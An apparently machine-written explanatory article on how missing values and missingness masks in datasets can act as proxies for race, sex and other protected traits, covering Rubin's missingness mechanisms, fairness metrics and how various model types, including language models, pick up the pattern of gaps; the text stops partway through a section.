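# How models learn to use missing data as a stand-in for race, sex and other protected traits

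## Missing values, protected traits and proxies

A missing value is an entry that a record has room for but does not contain, such as the result of a blood test nobody ordered, the answer to a survey question someone skipped, or the credit score of a person who has never borrowed. Most large collections of records about people have missing values, and statisticians have studied them mainly as an obstacle to accurate estimates. They create a different problem in machine learning, because a model that learns to predict an outcome from past records can also learn from which values are missing. If blanks are more common among women or Black patients, for example, the pattern of blanks carries information about sex or race even when the model's inputs include neither. The blanks can then serve as a proxy, which is an input that carries information about a trait and takes its place. Law or policy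 may forbid the model to use the trait itself.

### Two records with a blank

Two invented records each have a missing value. One is a hospital's record of a patient whose blood lactate nobody measured. Doctors check lactate when they suspect a severe infection. The other is a bank's record of a loan applicant with no credit score.

| | Patient | Loan applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Features | age 58, blood pressure 142, lactate blank | income $41,000, 3 years in job, credit score blank |
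| Missingness mask (M) | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Features after imputation | 58, 142, 1.8 | $41,000, 3, 690 |
| Label (Y) | died in hospital: no | defaulted within two years: no |

Features are the inputs a model uses to make a prediction. The label is the outcome the model is trained to predict, which is known for past records but not for a new patient or applicant.

The missingness mask is a list that marks each value as absent (1) or present (0). *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) uses the same coding, but much of the literature reverses it, so a formula copied from one paper into another can swap "missing" and "observed" without anyone noticing. A missingness indicator is a single entry of the mask given to the model as its own input, such as "lactate absent: yes".

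Imputation means replacing a missing value with an estimate. The 1.8 in the patient's row is the average lactate among patients who had the test. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) calls this population mean imputation and compares it with group mean imputation, which uses the average among tested patients of the same group, such as the same sex. Other methods predict the missing value from the rest of the record, or draw several plausible values to reflect the uncertainty. Whatever the method, the row now looks complete, and it doesn't show whether the 1.8 was estimated or measured unless the analyst includes the mask.

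Most of the theory assumes that a blank hides a real value. This is true of a patient whose lactate level wasn't recorded, but a loan applicant who has never borrowed may have no credit score to record. Van Buuren's *2.2 Concepts in incomplete data*, a section of an online textbook, gives a more extreme example from a clinical trial that measures quality of life. The score is undefined for a participant who has died, so it makes little sense to fill it in. Sometimes it is unclear whether the mask should mark a value as missing. If a form asks people to tick each disease they have, an empty box may mean "no" or a skipped question, and it is impossible to tell which from the data alone.

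Both people also have a protected trait, written A, whether or not it appears in their records. A protected trait is a characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, on which law or policy restricts decisions. The textbook chapter *Classification* lists race, sex (extending to sexual orientation), religion, disability status and place of birth among the categories that United States law protects. The same chapter warns that writing the trait separately does not make the remaining features neutral, since together they may encode it.

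### Rubin's three mechanisms

The standard theory of missing data, which the statistician Donald Rubin set out in 1976, describes the process that produces blanks as the probability of a particular mask, given all the values in the record, including the missing ones. In symbols, this is P(M | observed values, unobserved values). The three mechanisms differ in which of these values the probability depends on.

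Mohan and Pearl give the example of a school survey. Age and sex come from the school's files, so they are never missing, but students report their own weight, and some leave it out.

- Missing completely at random (MCAR): P(M | observed values, unobserved values) = P(M). Some students lose their questionnaires by accident. The blank has nothing to do with any value, observed or not.
- Missing at random (MAR): P(M | observed values, unobserved values) = P(M | observed values). Teenagers of a rebellious age refuse to give their weight. Age is on file, and among students of the same age a blank has nothing to do with weight.
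- Missing not at random (MNAR): the expression does not simplify. Obese students leave the question blank out of embarrassment, so the chance of a blank depends on the very value that is absent, even among students of the same age and sex.

The name "missing at random" is unfortunate because it allows blanks to follow a strong pattern, provided that observed values account for it. Mohan and Pearl cite several authors who call the term a misnomer. In *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out that Rubin's 1976 paper never mentions "missing completely at random"; it pairs "missing at random" with another condition, "observed at random". They also found that Rubin's definition concerned only the mask that occurred, whereas most later authors require the condition to hold for every mask that could have occurred. The definitions above follow the later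 usage, as does much current work. For example, *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) sets out the same three categories for machine-learning readers.

It is hard to tell which mechanism produced a given set of blanks. Van Buuren states that no test can separate MAR from MNAR, because the test would need the missing information. But according to Mohan and Pearl, if an analyst commits to a diagram of what causes what, including what causes the blanks, the available data can sometimes contradict it. The analyst can then reject some wrong assumptions, but can't prove that an assumption is right. Few analysts try this in practice. Jeanselme and colleagues cite a literature review in which 65% of machine-learning papers on clinical applications mentioned missing data, but fewer than 10% reported their assumptions about it.

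### What the mechanisms were for

In a 1973 draft titled *Missing at Random*, Rubin observed that most articles on missing values assumed the data were missing at random (MAR) and ignored whatever had caused the gaps. He asked when this was justified for estimation. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) showed that an analyst using likelihood or Bayesian inference, two broad families of methods, may ignore the cause of the gaps if the data are MAR and one side condition holds.

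The reasoning is short enough to follow in full. Let θ stand for whatever describes the values themselves, such as the average weight of students, and φ for whatever governs the blanks. The analyst has the observed values and the mask. Under MAR their joint probability splits into two factors:

P(observed values, M | θ, φ) = P(M | observed values, φ) × P(observed values | θ)

Only the last factor contains θ, so the same θ maximizes both the probability of the observed values and the joint probability of the observed values and the mask. The analyst can therefore drop the factor for the mask without losing information about θ. This requires θ and φ to be "distinct", meaning that knowing one puts no limit on the other. Under MNAR the split generally fails, because the chance that a value is missing depends on hidden values that θ also describes.

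Statisticians call a mechanism that meets these conditions "ignorable", another term that can mislead. The analyst must still take account of the observed values that affect which data are missing, but Seaman and colleagues worry that practitioners read the term as broad permission to forget that data are missing.

Van Buuren describes a growth study that records children's sex and weight, but some of the weights are missing. In an example with invented numbers, 100 boys average 60 kg and 100 girls average 54 kg, and 40 boys and 10 girls have no recorded weight, for reasons unrelated to weight within either sex. The average of the 150 recorded weights is 56.4 kg, which is too low because boys are underrepresented. Filling each blank with the average recorded weight for the child's sex gives the correct average, 57 kg. The mechanism is MAR, and it is ignorable for estimating average weight.

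If all we know about a child is that their weight is missing, guessing "boy" will be right four times in five. Rubin's conditions were not meant to rule this out. The factor that the analyst dropped, P(M | observed values, φ), contains the link between sex and missing weights. Dropping it is harmless for estimating weight, but a model that receives the mask as an input also receives this information about sex.

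Values can also be MNAR without their absence revealing a protected trait. Suppose heavier children of both sexes refuse to be weighed, and boys and girls have the same distribution of weights. The missing weights are MNAR, and the average of the recorded weights is too low, but a missing weight gives no clue to the child's sex. Knowing that data are MAR or MNAR therefore does not settle whether the gaps reveal a protected trait. Only MCAR rules this out, and only if the trait is among the values unrelated to the gaps.

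Removing protected traits from a dataset as a precaution can turn MAR gaps into MNAR ones. Jeanselme and colleagues classify gaps that depend only on group membership as MAR, on the stated assumption that the analyst observes the group. Deleting the sex column from the growth study breaks that assumption. Heavier children are then more likely to have a blank only because more of them are boys, and no remaining column accounts for this, so the same blanks become MNAR.

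### Proxies

Deleting a protected trait from the inputs does not stop a model from relying on it, because other features that are each only slightly correlated with the trait can together predict it accurately. If the trait helped predict the label, the model will tend to learn to reconstruct it from those features, and will make much the same predictions as before.

Computer scientists call these substitutes redundant encodings, and they call the hope that deleting the protected trait will be enough "fairness through unawareness". Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, dismiss this approach as ineffective because of redundant encodings. The usual examples are recorded values, such as a person's browsing history. A mask can also encode a protected trait if values are missing more often for some groups than for others. *Adapting Fairness Interventions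 to Missing Values* (2023) notes that the processes behind missing values can depend on race, sex and socioeconomic class.

A single blank may be only weakly linked to a protected trait, but weak correlations can add up in a mask with hundreds of entries. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) measured the correlation between having a missing value and belonging to a privileged group in several datasets that fairness researchers often use, and found it small, partly because few values were missing. If two groups are the same size and a field is blank for 30% of one and 20% of the other, guessing a person's group from that field alone succeeds 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With fifty such fields, each blank or filled independently of the rest, counting the blanks gets the group right about 80% of the time. Real gaps tend to cluster (a patient who misses one appointment misses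 several tests), so each extra field would usually add less than it does in this example.

That a mask could reveal a trait does not show that a particular model uses it that way, which takes tests of its own.

### Measuring differences between groups

Researchers who study these effects mostly report how a model's results differ between groups. Here, Ŷ is the model's decision, and Ŷ = 1 means that the model selects the person, for example for a loan, an interview or extra medical attention.

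Equal selection rates, also known as demographic parity, require the model to select the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, compare like with like. Among people with the same true outcome, the chance of selection must not depend on group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and for y = 1

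This condition equalizes both the share of true cases that the model correctly selects (y = 1) and the false positive rate, which is the share of non-cases that it wrongly selects (y = 0). A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only the condition at y = 1.

A model can satisfy one of these measures and fail another. Here is an invented model that flags patients for early treatment:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
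|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases | 100 | 100 |
| True cases flagged | 80 | 60 |
| Non-cases flagged | 90 | 110 |
| Selection rate | 17% | 17% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 12% |

The model selects both groups at the same rate but misses twice as many sick people in group 2. This illustrates Hardt and colleagues' main objection to requiring equal selection rates, which is that a decision-maker can choose carefully in one group and at random in the other and still pass. They add that when the true outcome is more common in one group, the requirement rules out even a perfect predictor, while equalized odds always allows one.

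Critics also object to equalized odds. When the outcome is more common in one group, the most accurate predictor will generally have unequal error rates, so forcing them to match can make predictions worse for some people. *Classification* answers that unequal error rates at least show who is harmed by mistakes. The chapter concedes a different objection, that the labels themselves may reflect past injustice, in which case equal error rates measured against them prove little about fairness.

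Hardt and colleagues call all of these measures oblivious, meaning that they depend only on the trait, the true outcome and the model's output, not on the features or how the model combines them. A gap between groups in any of these measures can therefore appear whether the model relies heavily on the mask or never receives it.

The false negative rate, the share of true cases that the model misses, will come up often in medical examples, where a miss can mean an untreated illness. Its gap is one group's rate minus the other's, which is 20 percentage points in the table above. Models of loan default, however, commonly count default as the "positive" outcome, so a false negative is a borrower who gets the loan and fails to repay, and a false positive is a creditworthy applicant whom the lender turns away.

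AUC measures how well a model ranks people, before anyone picks a cut-off for acting on its scores. It is the chance that the model ranks a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An AUC gap is the difference between two groups' AUCs. Because each AUC is computed only among that group's own members, the gap can miss a uniform drop in one group's scores. Subtracting the same amount from every score in a group leaves its order and AUC unchanged, but with a single cut-off for everyone, more of that group's true cases can fall below it.

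## Why gaps fall unevenly across groups

One group's records can have more gaps than another's because its members live far from a hospital, or because a clerk keeps misspelling their surnames. The blanks look the same, but the causes differ in whether they make the data missing at random (MAR) or missing not at random (MNAR), and in what happens when someone deletes the protected trait from the data.

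### Drawing the causes of a gap

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Mohan and Pearl add a node for each entry of the missingness mask and call the result a missingness graph. In the graphs for their school survey, the mask entry for weight has no incoming arrow under MCAR, an arrow from age under MAR, and an arrow from obesity itself under MNAR.

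The analyst classifies a graph by tracing every route between the missing value and its mask entry, whichever way the arrows point. A route is blocked, meaning it carries no association, once the analyst holds fixed a variable in the middle of it, for example by comparing only students of the same age. (The rule reverses for a variable where two arrowheads meet, but none of the graphs below depend on that.) The data are MAR if holding the fully recorded variables fixed blocks every route, and MNAR if any route stays open. An unrecorded common cause of the value and the gap leaves a route open because the analyst cannot hold it fixed.

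### Who gets tested

Jeanselme and colleagues describe three ways in which medical care can leave one group with more gaps than another.

Limited access to care is one reason gaps fall unevenly across groups. Suppose patients from a poorer group often can't afford tests, so fewer of them have a lactate result. In the graph, an arrow runs from group to the mask entry for lactate. Another probably runs from group to lactate itself, since groups with worse access often have worse health. This creates a route from lactate back to group and on to the mask entry, but comparing patients within the same group blocks it. The data are therefore MAR if the analyst has the group and it accounts for the whole link between lactate and missingness. If income affects both health and testing within each group, and the record omits income, the data are MNAR even when group is recorded.

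Collection guidelines built around another group can have a similar effect. For example, a guideline based on studies that mostly enrolled men might recommend a heart test for patients with chest pain. Women whose heart attacks cause nausea or fatigue instead would go untested. Sex affects the mask entry only through the symptoms in this case, so if the record lists the symptoms, the gaps are MAR with or without the sex column. A guideline that names the group, such as one that recommends screening only for men, makes the mask entry depend directly on sex, so the gaps are MAR only if the analyst also has the sex column.

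In the remaining scenario, values are missing not at random (MNAR). Professionals sometimes collect a value only where they expect a finding, as when a doctor orders a lactate test only for patients who look seriously ill. A severe infection raises lactate and also causes the pallor that prompts the test. If nobody records the pallor, the lactate level and whether it was measured remain linked even after accounting for everything in the record. Missingness then differs by group if one group has more severe infections, or if doctors are slower to suspect an infection in its members.

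Much therefore depends on whether the record contains everything the decision-maker saw. Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, prove a version of this for cases where past decisions remove whole rows. For example, a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. If a program made the past decisions from recorded features, an analyst can still estimate the chance of repayment given those features and the protected trait. If loan officers also relied on something unrecorded that directly affects repayment, no method can recover that chance, however large the dataset. They give an example of an unrecorded feature from the courts, where a judge can see whether a defendant's family has come to the hearing.

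### Refusals, questions that don't apply and lost data

Many gaps arise outside hospitals. *Fairness and Missing Values* sorts their causes into people dropping out partway, designers choosing not to ask everyone every question, and individual answers missing because the respondent refused or gave an unusable answer, or because the data was lost.

People who expect a truthful answer to count against them may leave it blank, and members of a group that often faces discrimination have more reason to expect this. Applicants for credit or a university place may deliberately leave out whatever would lead to a rejection. When refusal depends on the answer itself, as when people with a criminal record skip the question about it, the data are MNAR. When it depends only on how much each group trusts the organisation asking, the data are MAR as long as the protected trait is recorded. Other people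 leave blanks because they have trouble reading or understanding the question. *Fairness without Imputation* (Jeong, Wang and Calmon, 2021) gives the examples of print too small for elderly respondents and language too difficult for non-native speakers.

The same paper gives an example of questions that don't apply. In a US survey of high school students and their parents, the parent questionnaires of Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander students had 6–7% more missing values than those of White and Asian students. On questions about a second caregiver the difference was 15%, which Jeong and colleagues attribute to a larger share of single-parent families. Even when an answer is missing because there is no second caregiver, the blank gives information about the household, and through that about race.

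Data can go missing during record linkage, which matches one person's files across databases. When a match fails, part of the person's history is missing. *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* tested the algorithm that links hospital records in England, using records from children's intensive care. It missed 4.1% of true matches, and linkage errors affected Black, Asian and other ethnic minority patients more. This gives some reason to doubt the suggestion in *Fairness and Missing Values* that lost data may have less to do with unfairness than data missing because people refused to answer or a question didn't apply to them.

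The wider evidence is mixed. The review *Data Linkage* found 14 studies that compared linkage rates across ethnic or racial groups. Seven reported lower rates for minorities and five found no difference. In one Australian study, Australian-born mothers had lower rates because they more often used private hospitals whose data lacked mothers' full names. Data loss can therefore depend on group, but local record-keeping determines which group loses more.

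*Fairness and Missing Values* also examined gaps in three public datasets. Adult contains US census records labelled by whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS covers defendants in Florida, labelled by whether they reoffended within two years. Titanic lists the ship's passengers and whether they survived. About 7% of rows in Adult, 4% in COMPAS and 20% in Titanic have a gap. A standard test, which checks whether the averages of recorded values differ between patterns of gaps, rejected the hypothesis that values were missing completely at random (MCAR) in all three (p < 0.001), so the gaps are related to something in the data, though not necessarily to race or sex.

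The paper then split each dataset into rows with and without gaps. In each part, it measured how much two groups differed in their rate of the favourable outcome, which was a high income, no reoffending or survival, depending on the dataset.

| Dataset and groups compared | Difference in rows with gaps | Difference in rows without gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, white and other | 3.6 points | 10.4 points |
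| Adult, men and women | 11.2 points | 19.9 points |
| COMPAS, white and other | 7.2 points | 9.2 points |
| COMPAS, women and men | 2.4 points | 11.9 points |
| Titanic, first class and other | 27.2 points | 31.2 points |
| Titanic, women and men | 47.3 points | 54.6 points |

In all six comparisons, the differences are smaller in the rows with gaps, and the paper calls those rows "fairer". Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2026), in *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques*, think this reading could mislead. They criticize a 2021 study that found the same pattern in six datasets, but the objection applies here too. In both groups, people whose rows have gaps may simply be more likely to have poor outcomes. If 30% of one group and 20% of the other earn a high income, the difference is 10 percentage points. If both rates are halved, the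 difference falls to 5 points, but the first group is still 1.5 times as likely as the second to earn a high income.

### What the observed data cannot settle

An analyst can easily check whether gaps depend on a recorded trait by comparing the share of blanks in each group, but generally can't check whether gaps within a group also depend on the missing values. Suppose a survey asks 100 people whether they have ever been arrested, and 30 say yes, 30 say no and 40 leave the question blank. Perhaps the blanks have nothing to do with arrest, and half of the 40 have been arrested. Or perhaps only people who had been arrested skipped the question, and all 40 have been. Both explanations fit the same counts, so a bigger survey with the same proportions wouldn't show which is right.

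*Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) generalised this. Data can show how often each pattern of blanks occurs and how the observed values are distributed within each pattern. They don't constrain the missing values, so the part of an MNAR model that predicts those values relies entirely on assumptions. Replacing that part with a MAR version fits the observed data equally well, although the two models will predict different missing values.

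Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa (2026) refine the theorem in *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random*. They explain that the 2008 construction gives a truly MAR model only if filling each gap from the true distribution, given the person's observed values, leaves the overall distribution of complete records unchanged. Otherwise, a different MAR model may still fit the data, but with another distribution of complete records. They still hold that observed data cannot generally verify MAR.

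Mohan and Pearl proved that MAR is testable whenever two or more variables have gaps, but their definition of MAR is stricter than Rubin's. Rubin's lets a gap depend on any value observed in that person's record. Theirs lets it depend only on variables that are complete for everyone, which has consequences that can be checked against the data. For example, suppose income and weight have gaps and age doesn't. Under their definition, among people of the same age who reported their income, income must be unrelated to whether weight is missing. If it is related, the analyst can reject this kind of MAR.

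Two yes/no questions that can each be left blank produce nine kinds of record, and eight numbers are enough to describe how common each kind is. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) gives a MAR model and an MNAR model for this case, each with only seven parameters. Neither can fit every possible dataset, so data could show either to be wrong. They are testable because each assumes more than the definition of MAR or MNAR requires.

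In hospital data, the cause of a difference in testing rates can't be determined from the rates alone. If fewer women than men have a lactate result, women may have worse access to the test. Or doctors may test only patients in whom they expect high lactate, and they may expect it in fewer women. In the first case, if access is unrelated to lactate among women, the average for tested women is a fair estimate for untested women. In the second case, that average is too high because the tested women were sicker. To distinguish between these explanations, someone has to find out how the hospital decides whom to test, or test some of the patients it missed.

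### Deleting the trait

Deleting the sex column from the growth study turned MAR gaps into MNAR ones. To see when this happens in general, suppose that the gaps depend only on a protected trait A, so that group a has a blank rate of m_a and group b has a rate of m_b. Let X be the value that is sometimes missing and O the other recorded features. While A is on file, the data are MAR, because within each group the chance of a blank is the same for every value of X. Without A, the chance of a blank becomes a mixture of the two rates:

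P(M = 1 | X = x, O = o) = m_b + (m_a − m_b) × P(A = a | X = x, O = o)

When the protected trait A is left out of the data, the chance that a value X is missing can depend on X itself. This happens if the groups have different rates of missing values and X still gives some information about A among people with the same observed data O. The data are then missing not at random (MNAR). The gaps arise the same way as before, but A is now a hidden common cause of both the value and its absence.

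The growth study can also show the size of the effect. Weight is missing for 40 of the 100 boys and 10 of the 100 girls. Suppose also that 70 of the boys and 30 of the girls weigh more than 57 kg.

| | Over 57 kg | 57 kg or less |
|---|---|---|
| Boys with a blank | 28 of 70 (40%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Girls with a blank | 3 of 30 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| All children with a blank | 31 of 100 (31%) | 19 of 100 (19%) |

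Within each sex, a child's weight makes no difference to the chance that it is missing. Without the sex column, only the bottom row remains, and there heavier children are much more likely to have a missing weight. An analyst who knows the children's sex can work out that 70% of boys and 30% of girls weigh over 57 kg, which gives the correct 50% overall. An analyst with only the recorded weights gets 69 out of 150, or 46%, and cannot detect the error.

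If boys and girls had the same distribution of weights, deleting the sex column would leave the blanks unrelated to weight. In that case, it may be better to leave sex out of an imputation. *Multiple imputation using auxiliary imputation variables that only predict missingness can increase bias due to data missing not at random* reports that including a variable that causes gaps but is unrelated to the missing value can increase bias when the data are MNAR for some other reason.

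The effect of deleting A also depends on the other features. If they identify A exactly, X adds no information about it, and the data stay MAR. Deletion therefore does less damage to the handling of missing data when other features redundantly encode the trait than when it really hides the trait, although the same redundancy makes deletion a poor protection against discrimination.

Jeong and colleagues prove that data can be missing completely at random (MCAR) within each group but not in the whole population, and that the reverse is also possible. Suppose boys and girls have the same distribution of weights, but heavy boys and light girls tend to avoid the scales. The two tendencies can cancel, so that the pooled data are MCAR and the overall average is right. The recorded average is still too low for boys and too high for girls, and these errors can't be detected without the sex column.

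How much the switch to MNAR distorts results depends on the strength of these relationships. *6.2 Ignorable or nonignorable?*, a later section of Van Buuren's textbook, describes simulations by Collins, Schafer and Kam (2001) that left out a variable linked both to a value and to whether that value was missing. According to *Multiple imputation using linked proxy outcome data resulted in important bias reduction*, leaving out the variable made the same switch, from MAR to MNAR. This had a negligible effect when no more than 25% of values were missing and the variable's correlation with the missing value was 0.4. With 50% missing or a correlation of 0.9, it could bias the results, and which estimates were biased depended on the form of the missingness mechanism. However, the simulations concerned linear regression, and the error in an overall estimate can be small even when the error for a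 minority group is larger.

Bhatti and colleagues compared the mechanisms by removing values from complete versions of Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset. They made the MAR gaps depend on the protected trait. The mechanism made a statistically significant difference to group fairness in only 4 of 18 comparisons. This is weak evidence that deleting the trait is harmless, because two of the three imputation methods used the trait even though the classifiers didn't. The test records were also complete, so the classifiers' predictions couldn't depend on gaps in those records. The design does show that an analyst can use a trait to fill gaps while withholding it from the model that makes the decisions.

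## How a model picks up a gap

A model calculates with numbers, so the analyst or the software has to put something in place of a blank, and that replacement can change the prediction. How this happens depends on the type of model.

### Linear models

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the analyst replaces every blank with zero and gives the model a missingness indicator for each feature. Write x_j for the value of feature j and m_j for its entry in the mask (1 if absent). The model learns a weight w_j for the value and a weight b_j for the indicator. Leaving out a constant that is the same for everyone, the score is:

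score = Σ w_j x_j (1 − m_j) + Σ b_j m_j

A recorded lactate value adds w_j x_j to the model's score. If the value is missing, the indicator adds b_j instead. That amount is the same for every patient, whatever else is in the record.

*Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* points out that, if w_j is not zero, this is equivalent to a model with no indicators that fills each blank in feature j with b_j / w_j, because w_j × (b_j / w_j) = b_j. Training sets this implied fill to help predict the label, so it need not resemble the missing values. Suppose a model that predicts death in hospital has a weight of 0.5 on lactate and 0.4 on its indicator. The implied lactate of an untested patient is 0.8, well below the average of 1.8 among tested patients. That would make sense if doctors skip the test for patients who look well. But if the indicator's weight were −0.3, the implied lactate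 would be −0.6, which no patient can have.

The indicator's weight also depends on how the analyst fills in the blanks. If the analyst uses the average, 1.8, each blank contributes 0.9 to the score, and the indicator's weight must be −0.5 to bring the total back to 0.4. The two models make identical predictions, although the weight is positive in one and negative in the other. The second is easier to interpret because −0.5 is the difference between the scores of an untested patient and an otherwise identical patient with average lactate. If 40% of one group and 10% of another have no lactate result, the indicator lowers the first group's average score by 0.20 and the second's by 0.05.

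*Imputation for prediction* (Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2024) cites a proof that the best linear predictor gives missingness indicators zero weight when data are missing completely at random (MCAR) and non-zero weight when they are missing not at random (MNAR). The zero weight makes sense if the blanks are filled with the average, because an MCAR gap then adds no information about the label.

Simple indicators can't capture how a blood pressure reading can mean something different when lactate is missing. To capture this, the analyst can add products such as m_k(1 − m_j)x_j, which let the weight on feature j change when feature k is missing. The number of inputs then grows quickly, because every feature with gaps needs a product with every other feature.

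### Decision trees

A decision tree sorts records with tests such as whether lactate is above 2.0. It predicts a new record's outcome from the outcomes of the training records sorted into the same group. Gradient-boosted trees, for years the standard tool for tabular data, add up the predictions of many small trees.

When a value is blank, the tree's question about it has no answer, so many programs learn from the training data where to send blanks. Le Morvan and Varoquaux describe how XGBoost, a popular program for gradient-boosted trees, does this. At each question, it can send the blanks down the left branch, down the right branch or into a group of their own, and it keeps the option with the smallest prediction error. Programmers call a learned choice of left or right a default direction.

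Here are 1,000 invented patients:

| Lactate | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2.0 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 2.0 or below | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| Blank | 600 | 12 | 2% |

If the blanks join the high results, that branch has a death rate of 6%, against 5% for the low results, so the question barely separates patients by risk. If the blanks form their own branch, the rates are 2% for blanks and 11% for everyone else. If they join the low results, that branch has a rate of 3%, against 30% for the high results, which gives the smallest squared error of the three. The tree therefore starts by grouping untested patients with those who had low lactate. A later question can still separate the 600 blanks from the 300 low results, since their death rates differ.

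A tree that handles blanks this way uses the mask even though no indicator is among its inputs. It can also treat the same gap differently for different patients. For example, it might split on fever first, then send missing lactates one way for patients with a fever and the other way for everyone else.

### Records that build up over time

In intensive care, staff measure some things every hour and others once a day or never, so a table with a row for each hour and a column for each measurement is mostly blank. *Learning Patient Representations from Partial Observations through Reconstruction and Latent Prediction* (Krähenmann, Agostini and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15.6% of the cells had values for adults at a Boston hospital, and 6.1% for patients at a Chinese children's hospital.

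GRU-D, a neural network from 2018, was an influential early design for such records. It reads a record hour by hour and carries a running summary forward. Its inputs include the mask and the time since each measurement was last taken, written δ. It fills a gap with a mixture of the patient's last value and the overall average:

fill = γ × last value + (1 − γ) × average, where γ = exp(−max(0, aδ + c))

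The network learns a and c from the data. If a is positive, γ shrinks as time passes, and the fill moves from the last value towards the average. If a patient's last lactate was 4.0, the average is 1.8 and γ is 0.5, the fill is 2.9. Two patients with the same last result get different fills if one has waited longer for the next test, so the timing of care affects even the values the network uses in its calculations.

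Krähenmann and colleagues' own model skips missing values instead of filling them in. It turns each measurement into a set of numbers that represents the value, the type of test and the time. The model receives no mask, but its inputs still show everything staff measured and when. The researchers left out age, sex and ethnicity because models that rely on them can perpetuate bias in care, but they kept the pattern of testing, which they acknowledge reflects clinicians' judgment.

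### Foundation models for tables

Tabular foundation models have recently overtaken gradient-boosted trees on standard benchmarks. Developers train these models on a huge number of tables, most of them artificial. A user then supplies a table of labelled and unlabelled records, and the model predicts the missing labels without further training.

The leading models differ in how they handle gaps. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) computes an indicator for every blank cell and attaches it to the cell's value, and Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) keeps this design. The model in *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) fills blanks with the column's average, and its developers have not yet explored adding indicators. Google's model in *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) was trained on artificial tables that included missing entries. According to *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict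 Well?* (2026), TabFM also replaces blanks with the column's average by default. A user who tries the same table on several of these models may therefore give one of them indicators for the blanks and another none, without having chosen to.

Models that train on a single table also handle gaps in different ways. The benchmark *TabBioMed* (2026) ran two recent ones, RealMLP and xRFM, with gaps filled by averages and marked by indicators. SAINT, a neural network, learns a separate set of numbers for each column to represent a missing value. *NANO* (2026) includes this method among the established ones it compares. The learned numbers do the same job as b_j in a linear model, but later layers can combine them with other features, so the effect of a gap can differ from person to person.

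### Language models

To use a language model for prediction, someone has to write the record out as text. *JoLT* (2025), a method for making predictions from tables with a language model, leaves missing fields out of the text, which worked at least as well as filling them in.

In *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025) gave language models the laboratory results of 500 coronary care patients and asked for each patient's risk of dying in hospital. They compared leaving out missing results with marking them "Not measured". They also tried asking the model to work out what the gaps might mean, and separately tried giving it possible reasons, for example that doctors may skip a test because a patient is stable. The table gives the average log-loss for four sizes of Qwen-3, an openly available model. Log-loss penalizes confident wrong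 predictions most heavily, and lower is better.

| Model size (parameters) | Blanks left out | "Not measured" | Asked to interpret gaps | Told what gaps mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1.069 | 1.047 | 0.878 | 0.836 |
| 8 billion | 0.618 | 0.633 | 0.609 | 0.507 |
| 14 billion | 0.533 | 0.534 | 0.568 | 0.426 |
| 32 billion | 0.595 | 0.572 | 0.644 | 0.489 |

Writing "Not measured" improved the predictions for some patients and worsened them for others, so the averages barely changed. Telling the models what the gaps meant helped at every size, but asking them to work it out themselves made the two larger models worse. These models responded to gaps but interpreted them poorly, and the prompt writer strongly influenced that interpretation. Stronger models might need less help, since the largest one here was modest even by 2025 standards.

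Gaps can also disappear before the risk is calculated. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested systems in which a language model extracts facts from a doctor's notes and ordinary code turns them into a risk score. In 1,200 synthetic emergency cases, a system that asked about every missing fact was 99.4% accurate. One that treated missing facts as normal was 91.2% accurate and gave 8.5% of patients a lower priority than they needed. If the code records an unmentioned symptom as "no", it scores that symptom the same way as one the doctor checked for and ruled out.

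### What remains without the indicator

If an organisation fills in every blank and deletes the missing-value indicators to stop its model from using gaps, the data often still contain much of the information about which values were missing.

Filling blanks with a constant, such as the column's average, leaves a recognisable value. If the average lactate is 1.8137 and the laboratory reports one decimal place, every 1.8137 in the table was a blank. A decision tree can isolate these patients with two splits, one just below that value and one just above it. A linear model has a single weight for lactate, so it must score 1.8137 almost the same as a measured 1.8.

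Le Morvan and Varoquaux saw signs of this in experiments on 19 datasets. They deleted values so that the chance of a gap depended on the value itself, then filled the gaps with methods of varying accuracy. When the models had no indicators marking which values were missing, more accurate fills made the predictions of XGBoost and SAINT slightly worse on average. The researchers think this is probably because filling gaps with a column's average, although inaccurate, preserves the information that a value was missing.

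Other features can contain the same information as the missing-value indicator. A record that lists "blood tests this stay: 0" shows that lactate is missing, even if a number has been filled in for it. The number of visits, the length of the medical history and the size of the bill are weaker signs that a value is missing.

Gaps also tend to occur together. A laboratory often runs several tests on one blood sample, and Krähenmann and colleagues note that tests measured together have identical indicator columns. Deleting the lactate indicator achieves little if the model still has the indicator for another test on the same sample.

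### What a flexible model can recover

Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, proved a general result about filled data. The best possible prediction from an incomplete record uses both the observed values and the mask:

E[Y | observed values, M]

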